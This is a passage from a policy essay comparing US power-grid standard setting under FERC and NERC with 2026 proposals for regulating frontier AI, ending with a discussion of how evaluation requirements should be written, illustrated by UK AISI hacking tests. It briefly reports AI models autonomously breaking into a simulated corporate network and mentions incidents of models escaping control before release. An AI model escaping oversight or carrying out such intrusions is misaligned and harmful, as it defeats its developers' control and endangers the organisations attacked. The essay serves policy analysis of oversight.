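These premises overlap with the conditions that legal scholars set for self-regulation. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* lists three: the industry knows things that outsiders don't, its members have reason to police one another, and its interests match the public's. If the interests diverge, someone else, usually a government agency, has to hold the industry to account. Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue that all three conditions have eroded at NERC since the 1990s, though they think NERC's expertise is still a good reason to keep it in some form.

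Frontier AI differs from the grid in several ways that affect the agency's task.

| | Power grid | Frontier AI | Effect on the agency's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | More than 1,800 registered companies | Perhaps a dozen | Easier to monitor, but a few firms can block a vote |
| Connection | One physical network | Separate systems | Harder |
| Cost of safety | Many utilities recover it from customers | Developers bear it while racing each other | Harder |
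| Failures | Customers notice at once and agencies investigate | Theft or misuse may stay hidden | Harder |
| Existing rules | 107 voluntary standards in 2006 | Each developer's own safety framework | Harder |
| Pace | The same dangers recur for decades | New models arrive within months | Harder |
| Testing | Engineers can simulate a blackout but not stage one | An agency can test the model itself before release | Easier |
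| Sanctions | Shutting down a utility would hurt its customers | An agency could hold back a new model | Easier |

### Recognizing a weak draft

FERC has usually been able to tell when a grid standard was weak. It saw that footnote b put no limit on how many customers a planner could disconnect, and that the cold-weather rules assigned nobody to check exemptions. FERC has had trouble hiring engineers, because power companies can pay them more. But it had a lot of evidence, because large blackouts are obvious and investigators can reconstruct them from the grid's records.

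A standards body can misjudge a risk even when it has good evidence. First and Faugust report that in July 2013 a NERC committee ranked extreme weather as a "low priority" and concluded that the 2011 freeze had only isolated effects on the grid, although it was well known by then that the freeze had cut power to millions of people. More often, though, NERC has recognized a danger and been slow to act on it. Macey, Welton and Wiseman found that its reports and its leaders' speeches repeatedly identified new threats that its standards did not yet address.

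An AI agency would start with much less information. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the details of how a company trained and tested a model are either secret or known only to insiders. Government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret those details.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, notes that past experience in the nuclear and power industries shows how one company's security lapse can harm society, while frontier AI has little such precedent. FERC tests for a lowest common denominator by judging whether a practice protects the public "adequately". People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about what is adequate, and they have few past accidents to settle the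 argument.

Some AI failures may also go unnoticed. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original running normally, and a developer may never learn that a model helped someone plan an attack. An agency could ask developers to report on themselves, but Mitch and colleagues describe how badly this has worked elsewhere. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care companies to assess how well they protected patients' records. When it began auditing them, it found many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some did not use multifactor authentication. Developers' reports would therefore need independent checks, at least for the safeguards that matter most.

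Such checks are feasible because there are few frontier developers. At one point the health department had 60 investigators for privacy rules that covered more than a million organizations, whereas an AI agency could assign a team to each developer. It could also test models before release, as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does with developers who volunteer. Tests could show that a proposed limit was too lax, for instance if a model within the limit still gave dangerous help, but they would not reveal a theft.

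### Binding the drafters

FERC can order a standard by a deadline, and since 2011 NERC's board has been able to overrule voters who block it. Macey, Welton and Wiseman still consider FERC weak. They describe its duty to defer to NERC as "unusually stringent" and want Congress to let it request specific amendments. This overstates the legal obstacle, since FERC does not presume that NERC is right and can already order changes on specific matters. They have a stronger case that FERC has been timid in using its powers. Their examples concern the siting of power lines and the control of regional markets, but FERC's decade of waiting on cold weather standards would also support it.

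First and Faugust, FERC lawyers writing in their own names, say that FERC "has not hesitated" to order standards when it saw a gap. That is true of inverters and physical security but not of cold weather. Congress could give an AI agency the same authority but could not guarantee that the agency would use it.

No AI agency has such authority today, and an industry body could not replace that authority. Mitch and colleagues conclude from the power and payment-card industries that even industry-led rules need government-backed powers to enforce them. A voluntary body also has to keep its rules mild enough that companies stay. The leading developers already coordinate on risk through an association called the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI had not joined when Thomas wrote in April 2026. Congress could fix this by making membership compulsory, but other differences, such as hidden failures, would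 be harder to remove by law.

A vote on frontier AI standards would work differently because there are so few firms. NERC's ballot body had 473 registered voters in 2023, according to Macey, Welton and Wiseman, who say the major utilities have a "functional veto" because they can vote in as many as five of the ten segments. But those utilities have to agree with each other to use it, and 108 voters opposed the substation draft that failed with 60.75% approval.

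Suppose instead that 12 AI developers had one vote each and kept NERC's two-thirds rule. Eight would have to approve a draft, so five could block it. With six developers, three could block it, and with four or five, two could. So few companies could easily coordinate.

One company might have a veto in practice even without the votes to block a standard. The drafters might need data that only the leading developer has, or a company might threaten to move its research abroad. Thomas suggests replacing the ballot with a decision by a board, which would have a seat for each developer and independent directors approved by the supervising agency. This would remove the formal veto, but the leading developer would still control the data, so the agency would also need the right to demand it.

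Penalties might work better in AI than on the grid. FERC relies on fines and promised repairs partly because shutting down a utility would cut off its customers. Thomas proposes that an AI body could suspend a model that a developer released in breach of the rules. Blocking a model before release would disrupt customers even less, since they could keep using the old one. The threat of suspension would be less credible once hospitals and banks depended on the model, so the agency would have to act early.

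### Arriving before the harm

Most major grid rules came after something had gone wrong, such as the 2003 blackout or the shooting in San Jose. The public could still benefit from these late rules because the same dangers, such as overgrown trees and winter freezes, return. First and Faugust note that cascading outages from causes familiar before 2005 have been rare since, with major ones only in 2008 and 2011. They expect FERC to handle new dangers in repeated rounds, "effectively and thoroughly (if not efficiently)".

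The dangers of frontier AI may change before a rule is ready. Thomas observes that rules designed for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4 three years later. In 2010, NERC took an average of 21.7 months to finish a standard. A developer that released a stronger model every six months would release three in that time. Thomas also argues that some of the harms developers warn about would be irreversible. If so, an agency could not wait to learn from a first disaster which rule it needed.

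Governments have sometimes regulated before a disaster. Mitch and colleagues give the example of security rules for high-risk chemical plants, which exist partly because more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one. But government drafters can fall behind too. Reviewers found that the chemical security program's cybersecurity guidance had gone more than a decade without an update. The law authorizing the program then expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the rules.

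Thomas would speed up AI rules with a procedure from finance. Minor changes, such as an updated test, would take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them later. Larger changes would need public comment and approval within months. But a seemingly minor change can matter a great deal. If a developer must add safeguards once a model scores 50 on a test of biological knowledge, raising the trigger to 60 might look like a technical adjustment but could exempt the next model. It would be safer to let changes take effect before the agency reviews them only if they make the rules stricter.

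Standards can also keep up by specifying a result instead of a method. In an example from Mitch and colleagues, a standard might require a developer to stop sophisticated foreign governments from stealing its model weights, but leave the choice of defenses to the developer. The standard would then stay relevant as methods of attack changed, and it would take less time to draft. However, weak compliance would be harder to recognize, because someone would have to judge whether each developer's plan was good enough, and qualified reviewers could disagree.

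A precise number, by contrast, is fairly easy for an agency to check but goes out of date. Mitch and colleagues sketch a system in which the strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, the agency would have to keep lowering that threshold to avoid missing dangerous models.

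### Losing when another firm fails

Nuclear power is the classic example of an industry that polices itself. A disaster at one reactor could ruin every company that runs one, so the operators are, in a phrase from the literature, "hostages of each other". Macey, Welton and Wiseman explain that self-policing works best in small industries whose members are alike and closely connected. Brokers have a weaker version of this incentive, because dishonest brokers damage the reputation of the rest.

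NERC has long said that companies on the grid share an interest in reliability. Its former president Rick Sergel argued that what happens on one company's system affects the next, so "mutual interest exceeds personal gain." Competition has weakened this argument. Many utilities can still charge customers for reliability and earn a profit on the investment. But independent producers, which generated 46.9% of US electricity in 2022, raise their own costs when they spend more on reliability and may sell less power. Having so many kinds of company involved also makes it easier to blame someone else. After the 2021 Texas blackout, gas companies, power companies and government agencies all blamed each other.

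Much of Macey, Welton and Wiseman's case against NERC is about clean energy. They argue that established utilities have a financial interest in rules that suit their existing plants and hold back renewable competitors. Such rules conflict with public policy, but that is a different problem from a lowest common denominator, since a demanding rule can still favor old plants. They also say that NERC has been "reasonably successful" at keeping the grid reliable. They call the American electricity system the least reliable in the developed world, but note that most outages begin on local lines, which NERC's standards do not cover.

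First and Faugust attribute the friction between FERC, NERC and the industry largely to the law, which gives each of them a part in the same job. They think the system has produced a comprehensive set of standards and can adapt to new dangers. They are fair about the missteps, but they measure success mostly by what FERC and NERC have done. As recently as 2024, FERC had to order NERC to develop a full set of measures for judging its standards program. Without good measures, it is hard to tell whether the erosion that Macey, Welton and Wiseman describe has weakened the standards.

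Frontier AI is a small industry, but its developers are not connected to each other as utilities are. If a thief steals one developer's model weights, the other developers' models keep working, and some of the first developer's customers may switch to them. Developers mainly share a political risk, because a disaster at one company could bring harsh laws for all of them. That risk might not make them careful in advance. The nuclear industry, for example, set up its self-regulatory body only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

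So far, competition seems to have influenced developers more than fear of a shared disaster has. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in committing alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI shortened its safety testing before release. The companies also disagree about the danger. In 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist called fears of a threat to society "preposterously ridiculous".

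Yet competition can also make firms want a binding rule. A developer that would not delay a model by a month on its own might agree to a delay if its rivals had to do the same. Similarly, competitive generators on the grid complained that loose cold-weather exemptions would reward companies that didn't winterize. Thomas considers this the main attraction of compulsory membership.

The argument works best when a standard burdens every developer equally, which safety standards rarely do. A month of extra testing hurts a developer that is about to take the lead more than one that has just released a model. Mitch and colleagues add that Chinese developers may not face equally strict rules. American developers could therefore agree that they need a common standard but still bargain it down to what the most reluctant of them would accept.

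### Proposals that draw on the grid

Christopher Covino, a policy adviser, argued for a NERC-like AI body in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He was responding to a May 2024 Senate plan that encouraged rules for organizations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, but not for those that develop it. He compared this to regulating drivers but not carmakers.

Covino's argument is mostly political. He thought Congress would reject a new agency with the power to write rules for AI, but that self-regulation under federal oversight could win support from both parties. As evidence, he cited a bill for a nongovernmental body to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities. The bill had Republican sponsors and the industry's support. He conceded that small water utilities and technology giants are "in different leagues" as lobbyists, and that AI developers would prefer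 no rules at all.

Covino says little about whether NERC's standards are strict enough. He praises their range, "from cybersecurity to geomagnetic disturbances", but NERC wrote the geomagnetic standards because FERC told it to, so that example is better evidence for a strong agency than for industry drafting. He does ask for strong oversight by a technically competent agency and a voice for civil society, because he accepts that critics have valid concerns about capture and lax standards.

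He also admits that the grid's system took decades to develop, which matters more than he suggests. When FERC began its work, NERC could give it standards that companies already mostly followed. Mitch and colleagues found that security standards for AI were still underdeveloped in 2025, and that developers' frameworks drew on a patchwork of sources. An AI agency might have to order its first standards written from scratch, when supporters of strict rules have the least bargaining power.

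The RAND study compared security rules for chemicals, nuclear power, electricity, health care, payment cards and government contractors, and drew on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It found that industry bodies took the lead in electricity and payment cards, where one careless member could endanger the others, while the government did so in chemicals and nuclear power, where a failure could be catastrophic for outsiders.

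If the worst dangers of AI would fall mainly on the public, AI is more like a chemical plant than a power grid in this respect. This is a more serious objection to the analogy than NERC's slow drafting, because Congress could require faster procedures but could not make developers depend on each other as utilities do. Industry could still draft the standards, but the agency could rely less on firms' self-interest than FERC has.

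Mitch and colleagues also warn that industry-led standards may be less strict. They cite a 2019 federal review that found the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices a leading standards organization recommended. They expect mandatory government standards to achieve a high level of AI security and a voluntary industry certification program to achieve a "medium-low" one. An AI version of NERC would fall somewhere between the two. Companies may stay out of the certification program and government officials have no vote in it, whereas NERC's standards bind the whole industry and FERC can order stronger ones.

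The study cautions that it had too little public data to show which kind of system produces the best security, and that it drew on interviews with few current employees of AI companies. Because it is about protecting models from theft, misuse and tampering, it is more relevant to mitigation requirements than to who should decide how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

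## Who would write the standards under the 2026 federal AI proposals

American developers now write their own safety frameworks, and three states legally require the largest developers to do so. Under the 2026 federal proposals, developers would continue to write the frameworks, an industry-funded body would write them instead, or the government would set minimums that every framework must meet.

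### Frameworks that developers write themselves

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. The power grid's first mandatory standards also began as voluntary rules, but FERC could order NERC to improve them. California can fine a developer for breaking the commitments in its framework, but the developer chooses those commitments, and the state has no comparable way to order a better framework.

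Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through eight of the ten steps in making a pathogen. If a model reaches eight and the developer does nothing, the state can fine it. But if the danger begins at four steps, a developer that waits until eight has broken no promise. The law may encourage weak promises, because each added commitment is another one the company could be fined for breaking. Researchers and rivals can still criticize a published framework, which puts some pressure on the developer.

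The fines are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the maximum fines under the state laws between $1 million and $3 million. New York's limit for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). But an auditor can find that a company follows its framework perfectly even if the framework is poor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, distinguishes compliance with a framework from the framework's adequacy in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law, and argues that the state laws do not guarantee adequacy.

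A draft federal bill from Anthropic would also let developers write the frameworks. The company showed it to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The bill would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and apply a revenue test of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that they could certify themselves. Commerce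 could also never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Developers would have good reason to hire the most lenient evaluator, so there would be pressure toward weak checks even without an industry vote.

The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If its rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

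To stop a dangerous model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The court would owe Commerce no deference and would have to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public. A halt could last 45 days.

Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, since a court would offer some protection against arbitrary orders. In June, government export controls had led the company to disable its two newest models for a time, and Anthropic considered the controls excessive. But this does not explain why Commerce should be unable to write general standards, because published standards would also make arbitrary orders harder to justify.

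Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this unconvincing because a circulated draft shows lawmakers what the company would accept. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Hashim, a harsh critic, thinks the draft handles company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than the main House bill does.

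### Standards from an industry-funded body

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal in July 2026 (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*). Earlier that year, the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules.

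The Treasury plan would let AI companies and Wall Street firms help set the safety standards. This could correct one weakness of NERC's ballot, which gives hardly any weight to the people who suffer from blackouts. Banks are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, so they have a strong interest in strict rules on cyberattacks. But they have no special stake in rules on biological weapons, and nobody in the plan clearly represents the public on that subject.

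The plan's backers had not made clear how they would fund the regulator, what tests it would require or what the SEC would do. Of these, the SEC's role matters most to how strict the standards would be.

Google published its own FINRA-style plan in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in which a board of independent technical experts would review models. AI companies would fund the body, which would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States.

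During the voluntary phase, a developer that disliked a draft standard could threaten to leave, which might influence the text as much as a vote would. Hassabis's plan won praise from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, who are often rivals. Their support makes a law more likely, but it may also mean that each expects the standards to be easy to meet.

Thomas criticizes the proposals for such a body for not explaining who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested a finding. He proposes that technical staff draft the rules and that a board approve them, with two or three more independent members than industry members. Developers would jointly elect the industry members instead of each having a seat. The supervising agency would decide which companies the rules cover, because established developers might choose them to their own advantage.

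The agency could also use its backup power to issue a rule itself. FERC can remand a standard and penalize NERC, so Thomas overstates the contrast with FERC when he says it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response.

Thomas suggests that, while Congress debates, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would protect them from antitrust claims. The developers could then write testing guidelines for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to approve, and the government could buy only from companies that followed them. Thomas sees an incentive to join early, because early members would shape norms that are likely to last. This is also a risk, because provisional rules can stay in place for many years, as the old auditing standards did.

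### Minimums from the government

The leading House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department part of the job of drafting the standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. The bill would work in four steps.

1. Within 180 days of the law's passage, a new under secretary for AI security would issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, after public comment. The under secretary would review them at least once a year.
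2. Each large developer would write, publish and follow its own framework. A company would count as large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
3. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire a private assessor licensed by Commerce. At least every six months, the assessor would report on whether the framework and safeguards were adequate and recommend corrections.
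4. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it planned to do. The assessor would give an opinion on the plan within a week, and the developer would send Commerce a report on the whole exchange.

The industry could comment on the minimums but not vote on them, so Commerce would not have to loosen them to win a vote. Commerce could still make concessions, as the SEC did with its voting-rights rule.

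The bill gives Commerce less control over each company's framework. Unlike a grid standard, a framework would apply without agency approval. Commerce would have to write rules on when corrections are mandatory. Yet the bill's list of offenses includes failing to hire an assessor or respond to the assessor's report, but not ignoring the assessor's recommendations.

The text also leaves unclear whether a developer could be fined if its framework fell below the minimums that Commerce would write under section 3. The fines for inadequate frameworks come from section 4, which lists the topics a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but does not mention those minimums. A developer could therefore argue that it owed no fine as long as its framework covered every listed topic. A court might well reject this argument, because "minimum requirements" would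 mean little if companies could ignore them, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

The FRONTIER Act also treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could defend weak safeguards by predicting large medical or economic benefits. The assessor would then have to estimate both the benefits and the chance of a disaster, and both estimates would be very uncertain. FERC's test, by contrast, does not let a utility offset a weak safeguard with the general usefulness of electricity.

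Private assessors would design much of the testing. To get a license, an assessor would submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, and Commerce would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Commerce would also have to revoke the license if models that the assessor had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The risk of losing the license gives assessors a reason to be careful, and Anthropic's draft does not include this incentive. The developer would still choose which licensed assessor to hire.

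The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's draft. Commerce could raise this threshold but not lower it, so it could not respond if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without first going to court if the danger were imminent and met the same thresholds for death, injury and damage as in Anthropic's draft. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. That answers much of Anthropic's concern about arbitrary orders while still letting the government act quickly.

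ARI's blueprint would give the government firmer control of the standards. A federal regulator would set binding minimums for frameworks in five areas: weapons (such as biological and nuclear weapons), hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Developers would advise the regulator and write their own frameworks, but ARI says that "input is different from authorship." The regulator could add areas but not remove any.

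ARI addresses the lowest common denominator problem directly. It wants the regulator to use independent judgment "rather than averaging industry custom", and to require more than companies currently do if the science supports it. If one developer demonstrated a better safeguard, the regulator might require the same of everyone. A developer with a lead in safety might welcome this because it would raise its rivals' costs. Others might not disclose what safeguards they can provide.

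The minimum level of safety could never fall from one cycle to the next, although the regulator could relax technical details as methods improved. WECC's objection to a "one-way ratchet" is weaker here because developers could not vote against strict rules, but they could still lobby against the first set of standards.

One short passage in ARI's blueprint could matter more than any of this. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop work on the model until they settled the matter. The developer would lose time and money during the delay, which would give it a strong reason to offer a better safeguard. A power company that dislikes a new duty, by contrast, usually benefits from delay. A mistaken regulator could also do a lot of damage this way, so the quality of its staff would be especially important.

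ARI would have federal examiners test models and inspect companies, much as the Federal Reserve keeps teams at the largest banks. Private assessors could share the work later, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. Thomas doubts that Congress would pay for this. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. Hiring is the least certain part of its plan, given FERC's own trouble recruiting engineers.

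### More or less power than FERC

In the table, "open" marks points that the public accounts of a plan leave unsettled.

| | FERC and the grid | Treasury plan | Google and Hassabis | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | NERC | A new body, with AI and finance companies | A new body, with agencies and national labs | Commerce writes minimums; developers write frameworks | Developers | A regulator writes minimums; developers write frameworks |
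| Who votes | NERC's ballot body | Open | Open | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Can the agency order a change? | Yes | Open | Open | It can raise its minimums; no express power over a single framework | No | Yes, through its minimums |
| Can it reject a text? | Yes | Open | Open | No step for rejecting a framework | No | Yes, if a framework falls below the minimums |
| Can it rewrite a text? | No | Open | Open | Its own minimums only | No | Its own minimums only |
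| Can it set a deadline? | Yes | Open | Open | The bill sets most deadlines | No | Yes, through a fixed review cycle |
| Can it penalize? | Yes | Open | Open | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation per day | A court may halt a model for 45 days | Yes |

Anthropic's draft would give Commerce no authority over standards, whereas FERC can at least order a missing one. The state laws are also weaker than Section 215 in this respect. Google's plan would be weaker than Section 215 during the plan's voluntary phase, because grid standards are compulsory.

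ARI's blueprint would clearly give the government more power. The FRONTIER Act would give it more power over the general rules but less over each company's own text. The Act could be enough if Commerce wrote precise minimums. If Commerce required only that a framework "identify risk thresholds", for example, developers would still choose the thresholds. Commerce could not send a framework back the way FERC can remand a standard. A good assessor might object, but the developer could decline the advice.

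The Treasury plan could give the SEC more or less power over industry-written standards than FERC has. The SEC could edit the rules of a body with FINRA's legal position, but a body that merely reported to the SEC might face no binding review.

### Who should set the standards, and who should pay

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026). They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also asked it to require independent evaluations and let states go beyond the federal rules. They cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents, whistleblower accounts, and companies' lack of openness about models that had escaped control before release.

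These are good reasons to inspect companies and punish violations, but like the 2003 blackout, they are weaker evidence about who should draft the rules. A company that hides an incident breaks trust no matter who wrote its obligations. The stronger argument for the coalition's position is about incentives, since a company that would hide a failure would probably also try to keep the rule on reporting it narrow.

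Thomas argues the opposite, based on recent constitutional law. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so government standards could change with each administration. The president could not remove members of a private board who serve long, staggered terms. This would only partly protect the drafting from politics, because an agency would still have to approve the rules and could refuse strict ones.

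Writers for the Council on Foreign Relations, including two former government AI officials, accept that a FINRA-style body could work but object to how such bodies are usually funded. They would have companies pay for shared testing equipment but use only non-industry money for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". They cite the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, because companies had been paying the agencies that rated their bonds. Thomas considers congressional funding too unstable. He would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers.

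A compulsory charge is less dangerous than a fee that a company can withhold or take to a friendlier evaluator. But the grid's history suggests that votes can matter more than funding. NERC changed its ride-through standard because it lost three ballots, and there is no sign that anyone threatened its budget. The council's proposal would therefore remove one source of influence, but that would not be enough if developers still had to approve the text.

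The same paper points out that the science of testing AI is unsettled, which would be a problem no matter who wrote the standards. Models soon reach top scores on benchmarks, and a result may not hold after the developer changes the model. A standards body would also hold secrets about every leading developer's unreleased models, which would make it a major target for spies.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that one private body should write standards, investigate companies and decide which models to allow. It proposes several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already knows its subject. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology might answer to the health department. This would help with the shortage of expertise, because each agency would review drafts in its own field.

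But the same few developers would deal with all of these bodies, and one safeguard often serves several purposes. For instance, a system that blocks dangerous requests has to handle questions about both viruses and computer networks, and two bodies might set conflicting rules for it. Cato acknowledges that companies might also seek out the more lenient body. Although it wants private bodies to do most of the technical work, it would have a public one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set a minimum for all evaluations to prevent a race toward weak standards.

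### Congress at the end of 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws would do more harm than good. Hashim expects the FRONTIER Act to also displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. Instead of the state audit, very large Illinois developers would then face a federal assessment of adequacy, and other large developers would face only a federal compliance audit.

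In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been working on a bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that sources considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. By late October, disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). If that account is right, a single developer delayed a federal bill without any formal vote or veto.

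Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed a separate framework. In response, Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for Cato, argues that any federal law should replace the differing state rules with a single national one. The coalition instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, which would let them make up for a weak federal standard.

The White House has meanwhile been reviewing models under its own process. FERC's orders are public, but IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that by September the White House had described its process to a handful of companies without publishing the details. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for the criteria, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

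The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the next Congress will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

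## Who should draft evaluation and mitigation requirements

Several of the federal proposals would have one body draft every kind of AI safety standard. That may be a mistake, because evaluation and mitigation requirements call for different knowledge. Government security agencies and outside specialists often have the knowledge of attackers and their targets needed to write a good test. The developer usually knows most about how a model and its defenses work, which is the knowledge needed to write a good rule on safeguards.

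Developers also have a stronger conflict of interest when drafting evaluations than when drafting mitigations. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the rules on safeguards never apply, however strict they are. An easy test can therefore save a developer the whole cost of complying with those rules.

### What the text of an evaluation requirement must fix

An evaluation requirement must specify the threat, the test, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, whether its safeguards are on, what result triggers action, and who sees that result. If a rule leaves any of these open, a developer can comply with it and still learn little about the danger.

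The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published hacking tests on December 1, 2026 that show how much these choices matter. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login details for it and had to take control of the company's research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

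| What the text must fix | AISI's choice for Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Threat | A model breaking into a well-defended company without human help |
| Test | A simulated network with automated protection but nobody responding to the attack |
| Effort | Repeated runs; GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (pieces of text) |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Result that triggers action | None set by AISI, though it said the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating |
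| Who sees the results | Everyone, in a technical report that lists the test's flaws |

GPT-6 Astra's scores on other hacking tests varied widely. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38% (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). If a rule required safeguards for any model that scored at least 50% on "a recognized exploit test", GPT-6 Astra's developer could avoid them by choosing any of these tests except ExploitBench.

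A rule that names one test permanently has the opposite problem, because models eventually reach the top score. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% five years later. Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling near 93%, since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains how AISI replaced adapted public hacking puzzles with custom networks based on studies of how AI might cause harm.

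Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended or than a comparable real network might be. No security team was watching, AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. An error in a router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, many real companies have weaker defenses than Zero Energy, and AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

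A developer near a threshold could use any of these conditions to argue that a bad result shouldn't count, and some of those arguments would be right. For example, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that hacking tests include active defenders, which would make the tests more realistic and also harder for the model. It is safer to settle the test conditions before anyone sees the results.

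A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers gave up early. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* cites an AISI analysis of how quickly models were becoming able to complete longer hacking tasks. The trend was about 60% steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. The smaller budget would have ended GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy about 3% of the way through.

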